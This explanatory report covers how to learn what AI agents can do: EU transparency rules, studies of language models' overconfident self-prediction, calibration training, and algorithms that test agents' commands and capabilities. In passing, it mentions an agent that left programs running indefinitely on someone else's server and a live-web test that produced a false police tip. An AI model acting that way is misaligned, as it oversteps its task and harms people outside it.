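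Article 13 requires providers to give instructions only to "deployers" of high-risk systems. The definition of a deployer on the European Commission's *Article 3* page excludes anyone who uses a system for a personal, non-professional activity. The high-risk category covers listed uses, such as screening job applicants, and certain AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 13 would not normally apply to an agent that plans a family holiday, because the use is personal and the system is not high-risk.

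Smith's *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default* (2026) quotes draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026. Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk if its documents and advertising present it as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses. The draft also treats several connected AI systems as one if their outputs feed into the same decision, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). If the final guidelines keep the first rule, the developer of a general-purpose agent will have to exclude uses such as hiring or meet the high-risk requirements, including Article 13. Most developers would probably exclude those uses, and users would then learn what the developer permits but not what the agent can do.

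None of this is binding yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules. Article 13 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

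### Asking a language model whether it will succeed

An agent's own prediction has one advantage over any document because it concerns the exact task the user has in mind. To be useful, an agent's predictions must be well calibrated and discriminate well between tasks. They are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the tasks given a 70% chance of success succeed. They discriminate well if the tasks that succeed get higher ratings than the tasks that fail. An agent that succeeds on 35% of its tasks and always predicts 35% is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help anyone choose between tasks.

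Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could complete from those they couldn't.

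Next, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for each success and charging $1 for each failure. A contract with success probability *p* is worth 2*p* − 1 dollars on average, so a model should accept only if *p* is above 50%. The researchers chose contracts so that each had a 50% chance of being within the model's ability. A model that accepted every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could complete would average 50 cents per contract offered.

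The models had access to the results of their earlier contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the offers, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made roughly zero profit. All the models chose sensibly given their own estimates, but those estimates were too high, so they earned less than they could have.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied longer jobs, using 100 programming tasks that typically required changes to several files. They had a second agent, running on the same model as the one doing the work, estimate the chance of success before the work started and again after reading the finished code, which it could not run.

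| Model | Predicted success, after the work | Actual success | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

For all three models, discrimination was slightly worse after the second agent had seen the code. With only 100 tasks, the differences are too small to be statistically reliable, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation, that code that looks right distracts the agent from how hard the task was. In one case the estimate rose from 45% before the agent saw the code to 82% afterwards, and the code failed.

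Asking several models for a second opinion wouldn't have helped much. Before the work started, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

The second agent did become less overconfident when the researchers gave it a different instruction, which was to look for bugs before giving an estimate. For one faulty change, the estimate fell from 85% under the ordinary instruction to 25% under the new one. For GPT-5.2 Codex, though, the new instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount, so the model became more cautious but no better at spotting failures.

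These models are about a year old. Newer ones succeed more often, which would narrow the gap between predicted and actual success even if their predictions had not improved.

### Confidence during a long task

Agents don't seem to give reliable warnings when a task starts to go wrong, which might have made a poor forecast at the start acceptable to users. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every step of longer programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Kaddour and colleagues saw the opposite trend when a second agent judged the unfinished work. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. But it fell almost equally for attempts that succeeded and attempts that failed, so a user who stopped the agent when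 confidence dropped would have discarded good work as well as bad.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found a better signal at the last step. They gave five models difficult research questions, most of which required extensive web searches, and asked for a confidence figure at every step. The AUROC of these figures averaged no more than 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the last step.

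According to Li and colleagues, an agent's early confidence has little bearing on its final answer because it refers to a line of search that the agent may later abandon. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one switch to a new line of search, with an average of 8.5 switches per run. The researchers therefore recommend letting the agent finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to start again. In their experiments, this worked better than stepping in midway.

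Final confidence was much more informative for these research questions than for the programming tasks. One likely reason is that a researcher can check an answer against the clues in the question, while a reviewer who cannot run the code can only judge it by how it looks. If so, users should trust an agent's final confidence more when the agent could properly check its work. This explanation is tentative because the studies also used different models and asked for confidence in different ways.

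Training can improve the confidence figures that agents give. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model to state its confidence at each step and rewarded it according to how the whole attempt turned out. The main part of the reward was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average of this part is highest when the model states the true probability of success. If an attempt has a 30% chance of success, stating 0.3 gives an average of 0.79, while stating 0.9 gives 0.43.

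On simulated household tasks, the average gap between the agent's stated confidence and its actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent did not get worse at the tasks. It learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but was less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. The first ability matters more to someone deciding whether to hand over a task. The experiment used a small model in a simulated setting, with one training run per version of the reward, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a commercial agent.

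*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) proposes a separate program that estimates success from the agent's whole run. The program learns from examples, and each one takes a lot of work to produce because it requires a complete run and usually a person to judge the result.

Even a perfectly accurate confidence figure would measure only how likely the task is to succeed. An agent could correctly predict a 95% chance of setting up a file monitor, as Ash did, and still leave programs running indefinitely on someone else's server.

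### Self-confidence in robots

Robotics researchers have tried to produce a more detailed self-assessment by calculating it. Israelsen (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, presents a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. It is designed for robots that plan with a Markov decision process, which is an explicit model of the possible states, the actions, the probability of each result and how desirable each result is. The framework scores five factors:

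- **Outcome assessment:** how well the task is likely to go, according to the robot's model
- **Solver quality:** how good the planning program is at finding a plan for this task
- **Model quality:** how well the robot's model matches the real world
- **Alignment quality:** how well the robot's task matches what the user wants
- **Past experience:** how the robot has done on earlier tasks

*Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) divides an agent's self-confidence into separate factors, one of which measures how well the system has translated the user's intentions into a task. Separate factors make a low score easier to act on. The user might choose an easier task if the outcome score is low, or rephrase the request if the intent score is low.

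An earlier approach relied on experts to assign confidence values in advance for every situation a robot might meet. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) describes a newer method that instead uses information the robot already produces while planning.

The cafe robot shows why model quality needs its own score. Suppose the robot keeps trying to pick up a can until it holds the can or runs out of charge. With the probabilities in its `pick-item` entry, it will succeed 78% of the time (0.7 ÷ 0.9). But if its internal model leaves out the battery and treats battery failures as "no change", the robot will calculate that it is certain to succeed eventually. A better planning program wouldn't fix this error, because it comes from the model, not the calculation.

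The framework also needs an explicit model of the robot's world. Agents based on language models usually have no such model of the websites and files they work with, so the framework can't calculate these scores for them.

### When to rely on these accounts

A developer's documents are good evidence about things the developer decided, such as which tools an agent has, when it asks for approval and whether a rollback also restores the database. What they say about an agent's limits is also fairly trustworthy, since developers have little reason to invent limits. An agent's stated confidence is good enough when errors do little harm, for example when a user wants to know which of 50 research answers to run again.

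Independent testing is necessary when a user needs to know how often an agent succeeds on a particular kind of task, or when a side effect could be serious and hard to undo. It is also necessary when a customer has added tools or permissions the developer never tested, and after an update that could have changed the results.

Test results can also correct an agent's overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues used actual outcomes to rescale the estimates for GPT-5.2 Codex, which cut the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't improve discrimination, which was barely better than chance, so a user would learn roughly how often the agent succeeds but very little about which tasks it will fail. To learn that, someone has to test the agent under different conditions. Staufer and colleagues found documented third-party testing for only three of the 30 agents they examined,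 so most people who need this information will have to arrange the tests themselves.

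## Testing what each known command does

An agent's list of commands is a natural place to start testing. The names of the cafe robot's three commands don't show when each command works or what else it may do. A tester can find out by choosing tasks for the robot, or having software choose them, and recording what happens.

### Why a log of past work can mislead

Learning from a record of the agent's ordinary work would take less effort than testing each command, but *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (Verma and Srivastava, 2021) explains how it can go wrong. If a delivery robot has only ever carried blue crates, software that learns from its log may conclude that the robot can carry only blue crates. Some programs try to prevent this by ignoring properties that no command changes, such as colour, but that doesn't work if a command can paint things.

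A log can also lack evidence of a real condition. If every recorded drive stays within one city, the log doesn't show whether the truck can drive to another city. Likewise, if the cafe's owner charges the robot every night and the battery never runs down, the log doesn't show whether `pick-item` needs charge.

More data of the same kind wouldn't help in any of these cases. Someone has to intervene, for example by giving the robot a red crate. Verma and Srivastava cite Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causation, who argues that any amount of passive observation reveals only associations.

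In *Asking the Right Questions*, Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019) found a related problem with FAMA, a program that learns descriptions from recorded behaviour. When they gave it random three-step runs, it sometimes came close to the correct description quickly, but its accuracy kept rising and falling as more runs came in, so it was hard to know when to stop adding runs. Better-chosen runs might have helped, but someone would have had to choose them.

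### What the tester needs

The method in *Asking the Right Questions* and its 2023 successor both require three things:

- **Command names**, with their arguments, such as `pick-item (?location ?item)`.
- **A vocabulary** of predicates, each with its true-or-false test.
- **A simulator** in which the agent can carry out commands without doing harm.

The agent only has to accept a series of commands and try to carry them out. It doesn't need the vocabulary or an explicit model of its own behaviour. The procedure therefore works for both hand-written programs and programs that learned their behaviour, and the tester can repeat it after an update.

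The true-or-false tests have to be reliable, because the method assumes they never give a wrong answer. The simulator has to be accurate too, since any mistake in it becomes a mistake in the description. Verma and colleagues note that testers don't need a simulator where safety isn't at stake, but they don't say how to decide when it is safe to test a real agent directly. Anthropic's false police tip came from a test on live websites. For an agent that works with files and accounts, a disposable copy of both could probably serve as the simulator.

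### Where vocabularies come from, and what a coarse one hides

A tester can ask experts or users which properties matter. Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Gap*, had people watch or play with an agent and then list the concepts they associated with its task. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game, the concepts might include being on a ladder, holding the key and standing next to a skull. Each concept then needs a classifier, a small program that learns to recognise it from examples of states where it is true and where it is false.

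The vocabulary may leave out a concept the agent depends on, and Sreedharan and colleagues have a way to detect this. When a command fails in one state, their program lists every concept that is false in that state, since any of them could be the missing condition. It then samples other states in which the command works and crosses off each concept that is false in any of them. If none remain, no single concept in the vocabulary can explain the failure, so the vocabulary needs another one.

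Without such a check, a tester can easily mistake a gap in the vocabulary for chance. *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions* (Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, 2016) uses the example of a robot arm that places blocks. If the gripper is holding a block, `place` puts it at the chosen location. If not, the block stays where it was. If "in gripper" is removed from the vocabulary, `place` can have either result from the same described state, depending on whether the arm picked up the block beforehand. A tester who ran half the trials after a pickup would record a 50% success rate, even though nothing about the arm is random. That figure would depend on the mix of tests, as a benchmark score does.

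Srivastava and colleagues prove that if an agent's commands are predictable and the vocabulary keeps every predicate that appears in a precondition, a command can't give different results in what looks like the same state. The tester doesn't know the preconditions in advance, but when results do differ, it makes sense to search for a missing predicate before writing down a probability.

It is hard to include every condition for a robot that moves in physical space. The usual textbook description of picking up a block requires only that the gripper is empty and nothing is on top of the block. It leaves out everything else that could be in the arm's way. Srivastava and colleagues remark that the description would suit a robot that was infinitely tall, or that hung from an infinitely high ceiling, and that lifted things by suction or magnetism.

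Software can also invent predicates, as *SkillWrapper* (2025) does for robot skills. This saves the tester work, but the user still has to understand the result. Verma and colleagues note that an earlier method of this kind produced symbols that people could not interpret.

### Eliminating descriptions that do not fit

*Asking the Right Questions* presents the agent interrogation algorithm, which works out preconditions and effects by elimination. It assumes that a command always has the same result in the same state, so we suppose for now that `pick-item` never fails by chance.

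A command's precondition can require a predicate to be true, require it to be false, or not depend on it. The command's effect can make the predicate true, make it false, or leave it unchanged. The cafe robot has 5 predicates and 3 commands, each with a precondition and an effect, which gives 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 places to fill in. With three options for each place, there are 3³⁰ candidate descriptions, or about 2 × 10¹⁴.

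These numbers don't reflect that a predicate can apply to different arguments. `(robot-at ...)` could refer to either the starting point or the destination of `move`, but `(holding ?item)` can't appear in `move` because that command has no slot for an item. Some candidates are also redundant, since making something true has no effect if it already had to be true. Leaving these out reduces the total to 7¹⁵, which is still nearly 5 trillion.

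The algorithm never has to write out all these candidates. It starts with an empty description and takes one place at a time:

1. It makes three versions of the description so far, one for each way of filling in the place.
2. It picks two versions and looks for a distinguishing query, meaning a test task for which they predict different results.
3. It gives the task to the agent and discards any version whose prediction was wrong.
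4. It repeats this until one version is left, and then moves on to the next place.

Discarding one version rules out every complete description that includes it. For example, discarding the idea that `pick-item` requires a flat battery removes a third of all candidates, about 69 trillion. Each place has three pairs of versions to compare, so about 90 comparisons are enough for the whole robot if every query succeeds. Even 60 could be enough, since discarding two of the three versions at a place leaves only one.

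Verma and colleagues tested the algorithm on ten agents whose rules came from planning competitions. The algorithm had no access to the rules but recovered them correctly. Half of the results are below, with predicates counted separately for each choice of arguments:

| Agent | Predicates | Commands | Places | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 5 | 3 | 30 | 17 |
| Blocksworld | 9 | 4 | 72 | 48 |
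| Logistics | 18 | 6 | 216 | 68 |
| Barman | 83 | 17 | 2,822 | 357 |
| Freecell | 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 535 |

Gripper has as many places as the cafe robot and needed only 17 queries. The numbers are so low partly because the program stores each answer and reuses it when a query repeats. Queries took an average of 5 to 25 milliseconds for nine of the ten agents, but over two seconds for Freecell.

The researchers also tried two agents that reported the state as a picture, and wrote image classifiers for each predicate. The algorithm again found the correct rules, but it needed 252 queries on average for an agent called Doors, which has only 40 places. The number of places is therefore only a rough guide to how long testing will take.

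### Does `pick-item` need charge?

Suppose the tester has found that `pick-item` works in a state where the robot is at the red table, a can is on the table, the arm is empty and the battery is charged. The tester has three versions of the precondition to choose between.

| Version | Prediction with a charged battery | Prediction with a flat battery |
|---|---|---|
| Charge must be present | Picks up the can | Cannot pick it up |
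| Charge must be absent | Cannot pick it up | Picks up the can |
| Charge does not matter | Picks up the can | Picks up the can |
| **What the robot does** | **Picks up the can** | **Cannot pick it up** |

The tester first asks the robot, with its battery charged, to pick up the can. The robot succeeds, which rules out the version in which the battery must be uncharged. The other two versions predicted success, so this test cannot distinguish between them.

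The deciding query uses the same state, except that the battery is flat. If charge didn't matter, the robot would still pick up the can. It can't, so charge is a precondition. Everything else has to stay the same between the two tests, because if the can were also missing from the table, we couldn't tell whether the flat battery mattered.

This reasoning requires a state in which the command works. A tester who doesn't yet know that the robot must be at the table might start it at the counter, where `pick-item` fails whatever the battery level. In that case, the algorithm searches the states it collected earlier by having the agent wander at random (up to 60 in the experiments). Once it finds a state in which the command works, it rules out anything false in that state as a required condition. It then changes the remaining predicates one at a time to find which changes stop the command from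 working.

### How software finds a distinguishing query

The charge query was easy to think of, but others require several steps of preparation, so the algorithm uses an ordinary planning program to find queries. It sets up two imaginary robots, one for each version of the description, and gives each its own copy of the cafe. The planner then searches for a sequence of commands that, when given to both robots, leads to a point where only one of them can carry out the next command or where their two cafes no longer match. That sequence is the query. Verma and colleagues prove that the planner's problem has a solution exactly when a distinguishing query exists.

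The two versions differ at only one place, so the query always ends with the command under test, and everything before it is preparation. The response is the number of steps the agent completed and the state it ended in. For instance, a tester might ask a delivery agent to load the same package into a truck twice. If the agent completes only the first step and ends with the package in the truck, loading probably requires the package to be outside the truck.

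A language model could propose the queries instead. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) includes a prompt for a model to design a planning problem that tests a hypothesis about a predicate or an action, and to explain why the problem is useful. Such problems may be a good source of ideas, but unlike the planner's solution, they are not guaranteed by construction to separate the two versions.

Verma and Srivastava also consider queries in which the agent has to name the condition that wasn't met. Two queries per command would then be enough, one in a state where the command fails and one in a state where it works. The cafe robot would need six in total. But the agent would have to know the preconditions of its commands, and an agent that didn't might need to try the command in every possible state. Agents based on language models could simply give an answer, but their poor record at predicting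 their own success is a reason not to rely on it.

### Commands with chance outcomes

`pick-item` leaves the robot holding the item only 70% of the time, so a single run proves little. QACE (Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation), the method in the 2023 paper, deals with this by changing the queries and repeating them.

A fixed list of commands no longer works as a query. If the battery goes flat during `pick-item`, the robot can't carry out a `move` that comes next. QACE therefore uses a policy, a set of rules for which command to give in which state. Verma and colleagues give an example in which the robot clears a table:

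- If there is an item on the table and the arm is empty, pick up the item.
- If the robot is holding an item and isn't at the dishwasher, move to the dishwasher.
- If the robot is holding an item at the dishwasher, put the item in.

The full query also includes a starting state, a stopping condition, a maximum number of steps and the number of runs. A planner again uses two imaginary robots to find the policy, but it must now reach a difference between them whichever outcome occurs.

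QACE works in two phases. In the first, it learns only the preconditions and possible outcomes. Leaving out probabilities keeps the number of candidates finite, because a probability could be any number between 0 and 1. If an outcome appears even once in the repeated runs, QACE counts it as possible.

The second phase estimates probabilities by counting outcomes in the runs already recorded. If the robot attempted `pick-item` 50 times and ended up holding the item in 36 of them, the estimated probability of that outcome is 36 ÷ 50 = 0.72. Each command accumulates samples because it appears in the queries for many different places. With five predicates and five runs per query, each command gets at least 50 samples, according to the paper.

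Repetition also makes tests of preconditions more reliable. Suppose the simulator doesn't report an error when a command is impossible, and the can just stays on the table. A single failure with a flat battery could then be bad luck, since the robot fails 30% of the time even when charged. If charge didn't matter, the chance of five failures in a row would be only 0.2% (0.3⁵).

QACE also uses what it learns in the first phase to find new situations to test. Once it knows the preconditions of `move`, it can use the command only where it will work, and so take the robot to places where it can try other commands. If this directed search gets stuck, QACE falls back on a random search for a state in which the command being tested works. The random search could take extremely long in the worst case, but the directed search was enough in the experiments.

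### Three ways to measure whether a description is right

A description is **sound** if every outcome it predicts can really happen. It is **complete** if it predicts every outcome that can happen. Both properties depend only on which outcomes the description gives a probability above zero. Verma and colleagues call a description *correct* if it is sound and complete and all its probabilities are right.

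**Variational distance** measures how far the probabilities are from the true ones:

δ = (1/|D|) × Σ |P_true(s′ | s, c) − P_model(s′ | s, c)|

Here *D* is a set of test cases, each consisting of a starting state *s*, a command *c* and a resulting state *s′*. The distance is the absolute difference between the true and predicted probabilities of that result, averaged over all cases. A distance of 0 means that the two probabilities match in every case.

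A small distance can hide a serious omission. Suppose a tester runs `pick-item` only five times and gets these results:

| Outcome | True probability | Times seen | Estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item held | 0.7 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Battery flat | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| No change | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

If we count each outcome once, the average gap is only 0.067. The description is sound, because both outcomes it predicts can happen. But it is incomplete, because it rules out "no change", and a user who relied on it might think the robot was broken when nothing happened. Such an omission isn't unusual, since an outcome with a 10% chance has a 59% chance of not appearing in five runs.

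A worse omission can produce an even smaller distance. A description of the door-opening game that omits the 5% risk of losing the key has a gap of 0.05 for each of the two outcomes, and so an average gap of 0.05. It scores better than the `pick-item` description above, even though it leaves out what the player most needs to know. Someone judging a description should therefore ask for evidence that it is complete, as well as for a distance.

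### What the two theorems guarantee

Verma and colleagues prove two theorems about QACE. Both assume that some set of predicates, together with the known commands, can describe the agent's true behaviour exactly, that the tester can see the whole state, and that only the agent's actions change it.

The description that QACE produces in its first phase is sound if the tester's vocabulary contains only predicates from that set. It is also complete if the vocabulary contains all of them.

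**Probabilities.** The estimated probabilities approach the true ones as the number of runs per query goes to infinity, provided that the vocabulary contains all the predicates, the description from the first phase is sound and complete, and the outcomes of every command are identifiable.

Outcomes are identifiable if there is at least one starting state from which each leads to a visibly different result. For example, suppose a command either wipes a table or does nothing. The tester can tell which outcome occurred if the table started dirty, but not if it was already clean. The outcomes are therefore identifiable, and the tester should count only the runs that began with a dirty table.

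The guarantee of completeness holds only if there are enough runs for every possible outcome to appear, because the proof treats an outcome as found once it has appeared in any run. The experiments used five runs per query, which can't ensure that a rare outcome appears. The guarantee about probabilities holds only as the number of runs approaches infinity, so it doesn't give the size of the error after any particular number of runs.

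The assumptions fit a simulated cafe much better than the web. Other people change websites while an agent is using them, and much of the relevant state is on servers where the tester can't see it. An agent might fail to book a room because somebody else has just taken it. If the vocabulary has no predicate for that, the failure would look like chance. The procedure can still produce a useful description of such an agent, but the proof no longer applies.

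### Results for five simulated agents

Verma and colleagues tested QACE on the cafe robot and four other simulated agents:

- a warehouse robot that stacks boxes and sometimes destroys them
- a driving agent that may get a flat tyre on any trip and can change it only where there is a spare
- a first-responder robot that deals with fires and injured people
- an agent that controls several lifts in a building

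The driving agent was the smallest, with 4 predicates and 2 commands. The first-responder robot had 13 predicates and 10 commands. QACE learned from a single problem with at most seven objects, and the researchers then tested its descriptions on problems with twice as many objects. The variational distance was close to 0 for all five agents.

For comparison, they used GLIB, a method that Chitnis, Silver and colleagues (2020) designed for agents that explore by themselves. The agent picks a random goal that it has never reached, such as holding the blue block, and plans towards it using what it has learned so far. If the plan fails because a purple block is on top of the blue one, the agent can learn that a block must have nothing on top of it before the agent can pick it up. If it can't find a plan for any goal after several tries, it takes a random action. Chitnis and colleagues prove that,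 under mild assumptions, the agent almost surely reaches the correct description eventually.

Unlike GLIB, which looks for what is new, QACE looks for tests that would settle an open question. *Guided Exploration for Efficient Relational Model Learning* (2025) describes an idealised version of GLIB that has access to the true rules and picks actions whose results the learned rules predict wrongly. A real tester doesn't have the true rules, but QACE's comparison of two candidate descriptions is a practical substitute, because when they predict different results, at least one must be wrong.

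GLIB has two versions. GLIB-G sets goals about particular objects, such as one specific block, and GLIB-L sets goals about any object of a kind. The researchers could not connect either version to the cafe robot's software, so the comparison covers the other four agents, with 30 runs per method for each agent and a four-hour limit.

QACE needed at most 4% of the samples that GLIB-G took to reach its best accuracy, and it finished much sooner on three of the four agents. After learning something wrong, GLIB-G often got stuck producing and following the same plan. GLIB-L spent so long choosing goals for the complex agents that it ran out of time after a few samples. QACE also stops once it has settled every place, while GLIB has no clear stopping point.

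GLIB's descriptions have a different form, so the researchers could not use the exact formula for variational distance in this comparison. Instead, they took 3,500 random test cases, drew one predicted result for each, and counted how often it differed from the actual result. Even a perfect description does badly on this measure when outcomes are random. For `pick-item`, a result drawn from a perfect description would match the actual result only 54% of the time (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), which gives a score of 0.46 instead of 0, so each method's score has to be compared with the score of the true description.

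The choice of agents also favoured QACE. Four of the five came from planning competitions, so their true rules had the form that QACE is designed to learn. The cafe robot was a harder test because its software turns each command into motor movements, but QACE still learned an accurate description of it. None of the five agents was based on a language model.

GLIB did slightly better than QACE on the warehouse robot. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the robot having just two commands, one of which always has the same result, so a few observed runs are enough to learn them. But the extended version of their paper lists four commands for this robot. The driving agent does have two commands, one with a fixed result, and QACE was faster there. The explanation is therefore doubtful, and the reason for GLIB's lead remains unclear.

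## Discovering abilities that nobody has listed

QACE can test only commands that somebody has named, and many agents have no useful list of commands. An agent with a chat window accepts any request, and a game-playing agent's only commands are key presses. Testers have to find out what such an agent can achieve before they can work out the conditions under which it can do so.

One approach is to look for changes in the agent's environment. If Ganon is alive at one moment and defeated later, the agent can evidently defeat Ganon, whichever keys it pressed.

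### Turning recorded behaviour into candidates

Verma and colleagues' 2022 method needs the agent, a simulator and a vocabulary, but no command names. The software gives the agent random tasks, each with a starting state and a goal state, and records every state the agent passes through. It then translates the recording into the user's predicates.

Suppose Link stands two cells to the right of Ganon, facing up, and the agent presses three keys:

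| Key | Change in the game | Change in the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Link turns to face left | None |
| Left | Link moves one cell to the left | Link is in a new cell, next to Ganon |
| E | Link defeats Ganon | Ganon is not alive, its cell is empty, and Link is no longer next to it |

The vocabulary has no predicate for direction, so the states before and after the turn look the same and the software keeps only one of them. Each remaining change becomes a candidate capability. This recording gives two: moving next to Ganon and defeating Ganon.

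At first, a candidate's effects are whatever changed. The recording also narrows down the precondition. For instance, Ganon was alive beforehand, so the capability can't require that Ganon already be defeated. The software then replaces particular objects with slots and merges candidates that match, so defeating a monster in one cell and defeating it in another become a single entry.

The entry is still incomplete. If an effect was already true before the agent acted, the recording shows no change. Many things were also true when Link defeated Ganon, and most of them were probably irrelevant.

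### Completing a candidate with waypoints

To fill the gaps, the software goes through the predicates one at a time and looks for distinguishing queries, as it does for known commands. Here, a query is a sequence of capabilities, such as moving next to the monster and then defeating it. The agent doesn't recognize these capabilities, and the software can't translate them into key presses because the right keys depend on where Link is.

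The software therefore converts the query into waypoints, which are states for the agent to reach in order. It fills in details that the vocabulary leaves out, such as the direction Link faces, and gives the agent two consecutive waypoints at a time. The agent has to get from the first to the second in its usual way.

Verma and colleagues illustrate this by testing whether the monster, Ganon, has to be alive. In the first waypoint, Ganon is alive and next to Link. The second is the same scene without Ganon. The agent gets from the first to the second, so the software discards the description in which Ganon must already be defeated.

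### Assumptions, and results in four games

The method assumes that:

- an action always has the same result in the same state
- the software can see the whole state, and only the agent changes it
- the vocabulary is rich enough to express the agent's capabilities
- the agent can get between any two states that look the same in the vocabulary

The last assumption, which the paper calls local connectivity, is easy to overlook. It holds for Link's direction because Link can always turn round. It would fail for the cafe robot if the vocabulary left out charge, because a robot with a flat battery cannot return to a charged state.

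Under these assumptions, Verma and colleagues prove that the finished description agrees with every recorded run. They also prove that whenever an ability's precondition holds, some sequence of primitive actions leads to its effects. Their definition doesn't require the agent to choose that sequence. This makes little difference for an agent that searches through all the possibilities, but an agent with a fixed policy may never carry out the sequence.

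The probability of finding every capability approaches 1 as the number of random recordings goes to infinity, if each capability has some chance of appearing. The experiments were far from that limit, since each recording came from the solution to one randomly generated game.

Besides the Zelda game, the researchers used games about cooking tuna pasta, pushing blocks into holes to reach some cheese, and assembling a snowman in the right order. Larger grids required more queries in all four games. Policy agents needed more queries than search agents in almost every case, but took less time per query. The experiments measured queries and time, not accuracy, so the case for accuracy depends on the proofs and their assumptions. For the Zelda game, the software produced six capabilities, few enough for the researchers to show all of them to people in a user study.

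The first assumption is the hardest to accept when an agent is based on a language model, because it may handle the same request differently each time. *Learning AI-System Capabilities under Stochasticity* (Verma, Karia and colleagues, 2023) addresses chance outcomes, and Bramblett and colleagues introduced a more general method, PCML, in December 2025.

### PCML: intents and joint outcomes

PCML starts by letting the agent act at random in a simulator. It treats every change in the predicates as a possible intent, meaning something the agent might try to make true. It also extends each intent to similar objects, so if the robot has picked up one cup, picking up another becomes a possible intent too. Later tests add more possible intents to the list.

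This keeps the software from wasting tests on changes that are grammatically possible but no agent could make, such as putting a table inside a cup. However, an ability stays unknown if neither the random start nor any later test reveals it.

To test a capability, the software gives the agent the intent and compares the states before and after. It includes any changes beyond the intent in the outcome, so the description covers side effects without anyone having to look for them, as long as the vocabulary has a predicate for them.

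The paper's vacuum-cleaner example has three outcomes, which add up as follows:

| Outcome | Probability | Room clean | Battery flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean room, flat battery | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Clean room, robot at its charger | 0.25 | 0.25 | – |
| Dirty room, flat battery | 0.25 | – | 0.25 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | **0.75** | **0.75** |

The room ends up clean in 75% of runs, and the battery ends up flat in 75%. These totals don't show how often the two outcomes occur together. Only 25% of runs end with a clean room and the robot at its charger, and every run that leaves the room dirty also leaves the battery flat. The owner can't repeat the request right after a failure, because the capability requires the robot to be charged or at its charger.

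### The pessimistic and optimistic models

PCML keeps two capability models while testing. The pessimistic model contains only results the agent has produced. The optimistic model also contains every result the tests haven't yet ruled out.

Suppose the vacuuming robot has cleaned a room with a charged battery, but nobody has tested it at the charger with a flat battery. The optimistic model includes cleaning in this situation, and the pessimistic model does not. Because the models differ here, this is the test to run next. If the robot succeeds, the pessimistic model's condition for cleaning widens to "charged or at the charger". If it keeps failing, the optimistic model loses that possibility.

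Bramblett and colleagues prove that the pessimistic model is sound and complete with respect to the recorded results, meaning that it contains all of them and nothing else. The optimistic model is also complete, but it isn't generally sound because it includes results nobody has seen. In the first version of the paper, Theorem 1 states that the optimistic model is sound, but the proof in the appendix shows that it is complete, which also fits the way PCML builds it.

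These properties concern the recordings. Only soundness also holds for the agent itself, because anything in the recordings can happen, but the agent may also do things that aren't in them.

Every model that is complete for the recordings lies between the pessimistic and optimistic ones, so the gap between them measures what remains to be tested. When the gap closes, both models match the agent's true behaviour, provided that the vocabulary can express it and the tests have produced every possible outcome. The second condition is hard to meet, because even running each test 25 times, as PCML did, leaves a 28% chance of missing an outcome that occurs 5% of the time. The two models can then agree while both omit that outcome.

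### Searching for a test that separates them

It may take several steps to reach a situation in which the two models disagree. The robot might have to fetch the vacuum cleaner and drive to the charger before anyone can test cleaning from there. PCML looks for such sequences with Monte Carlo tree search, a technique familiar from programs that play board games. It simulates many sequences of capabilities, up to 20 steps long, and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. At each step of a simulation, it picks the capability *c* with the highest score in the current state *s*:

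score(*s*, *c*) = *Q*(*s*, *c*) + √2 × √(ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *c*))

*Q* estimates how much the two models will disagree if the sequence continues with *c*. *N*(*s*) is the number of times the search has visited state *s*, and *N*(*s*, *c*) is the number of times it chose *c* there. The second term is a bonus that keeps the search from neglecting capabilities it has rarely tried. After 1,000 visits to a state, the bonus is 1.18 for a capability chosen 10 times and 0.17 for one chosen 500 times.

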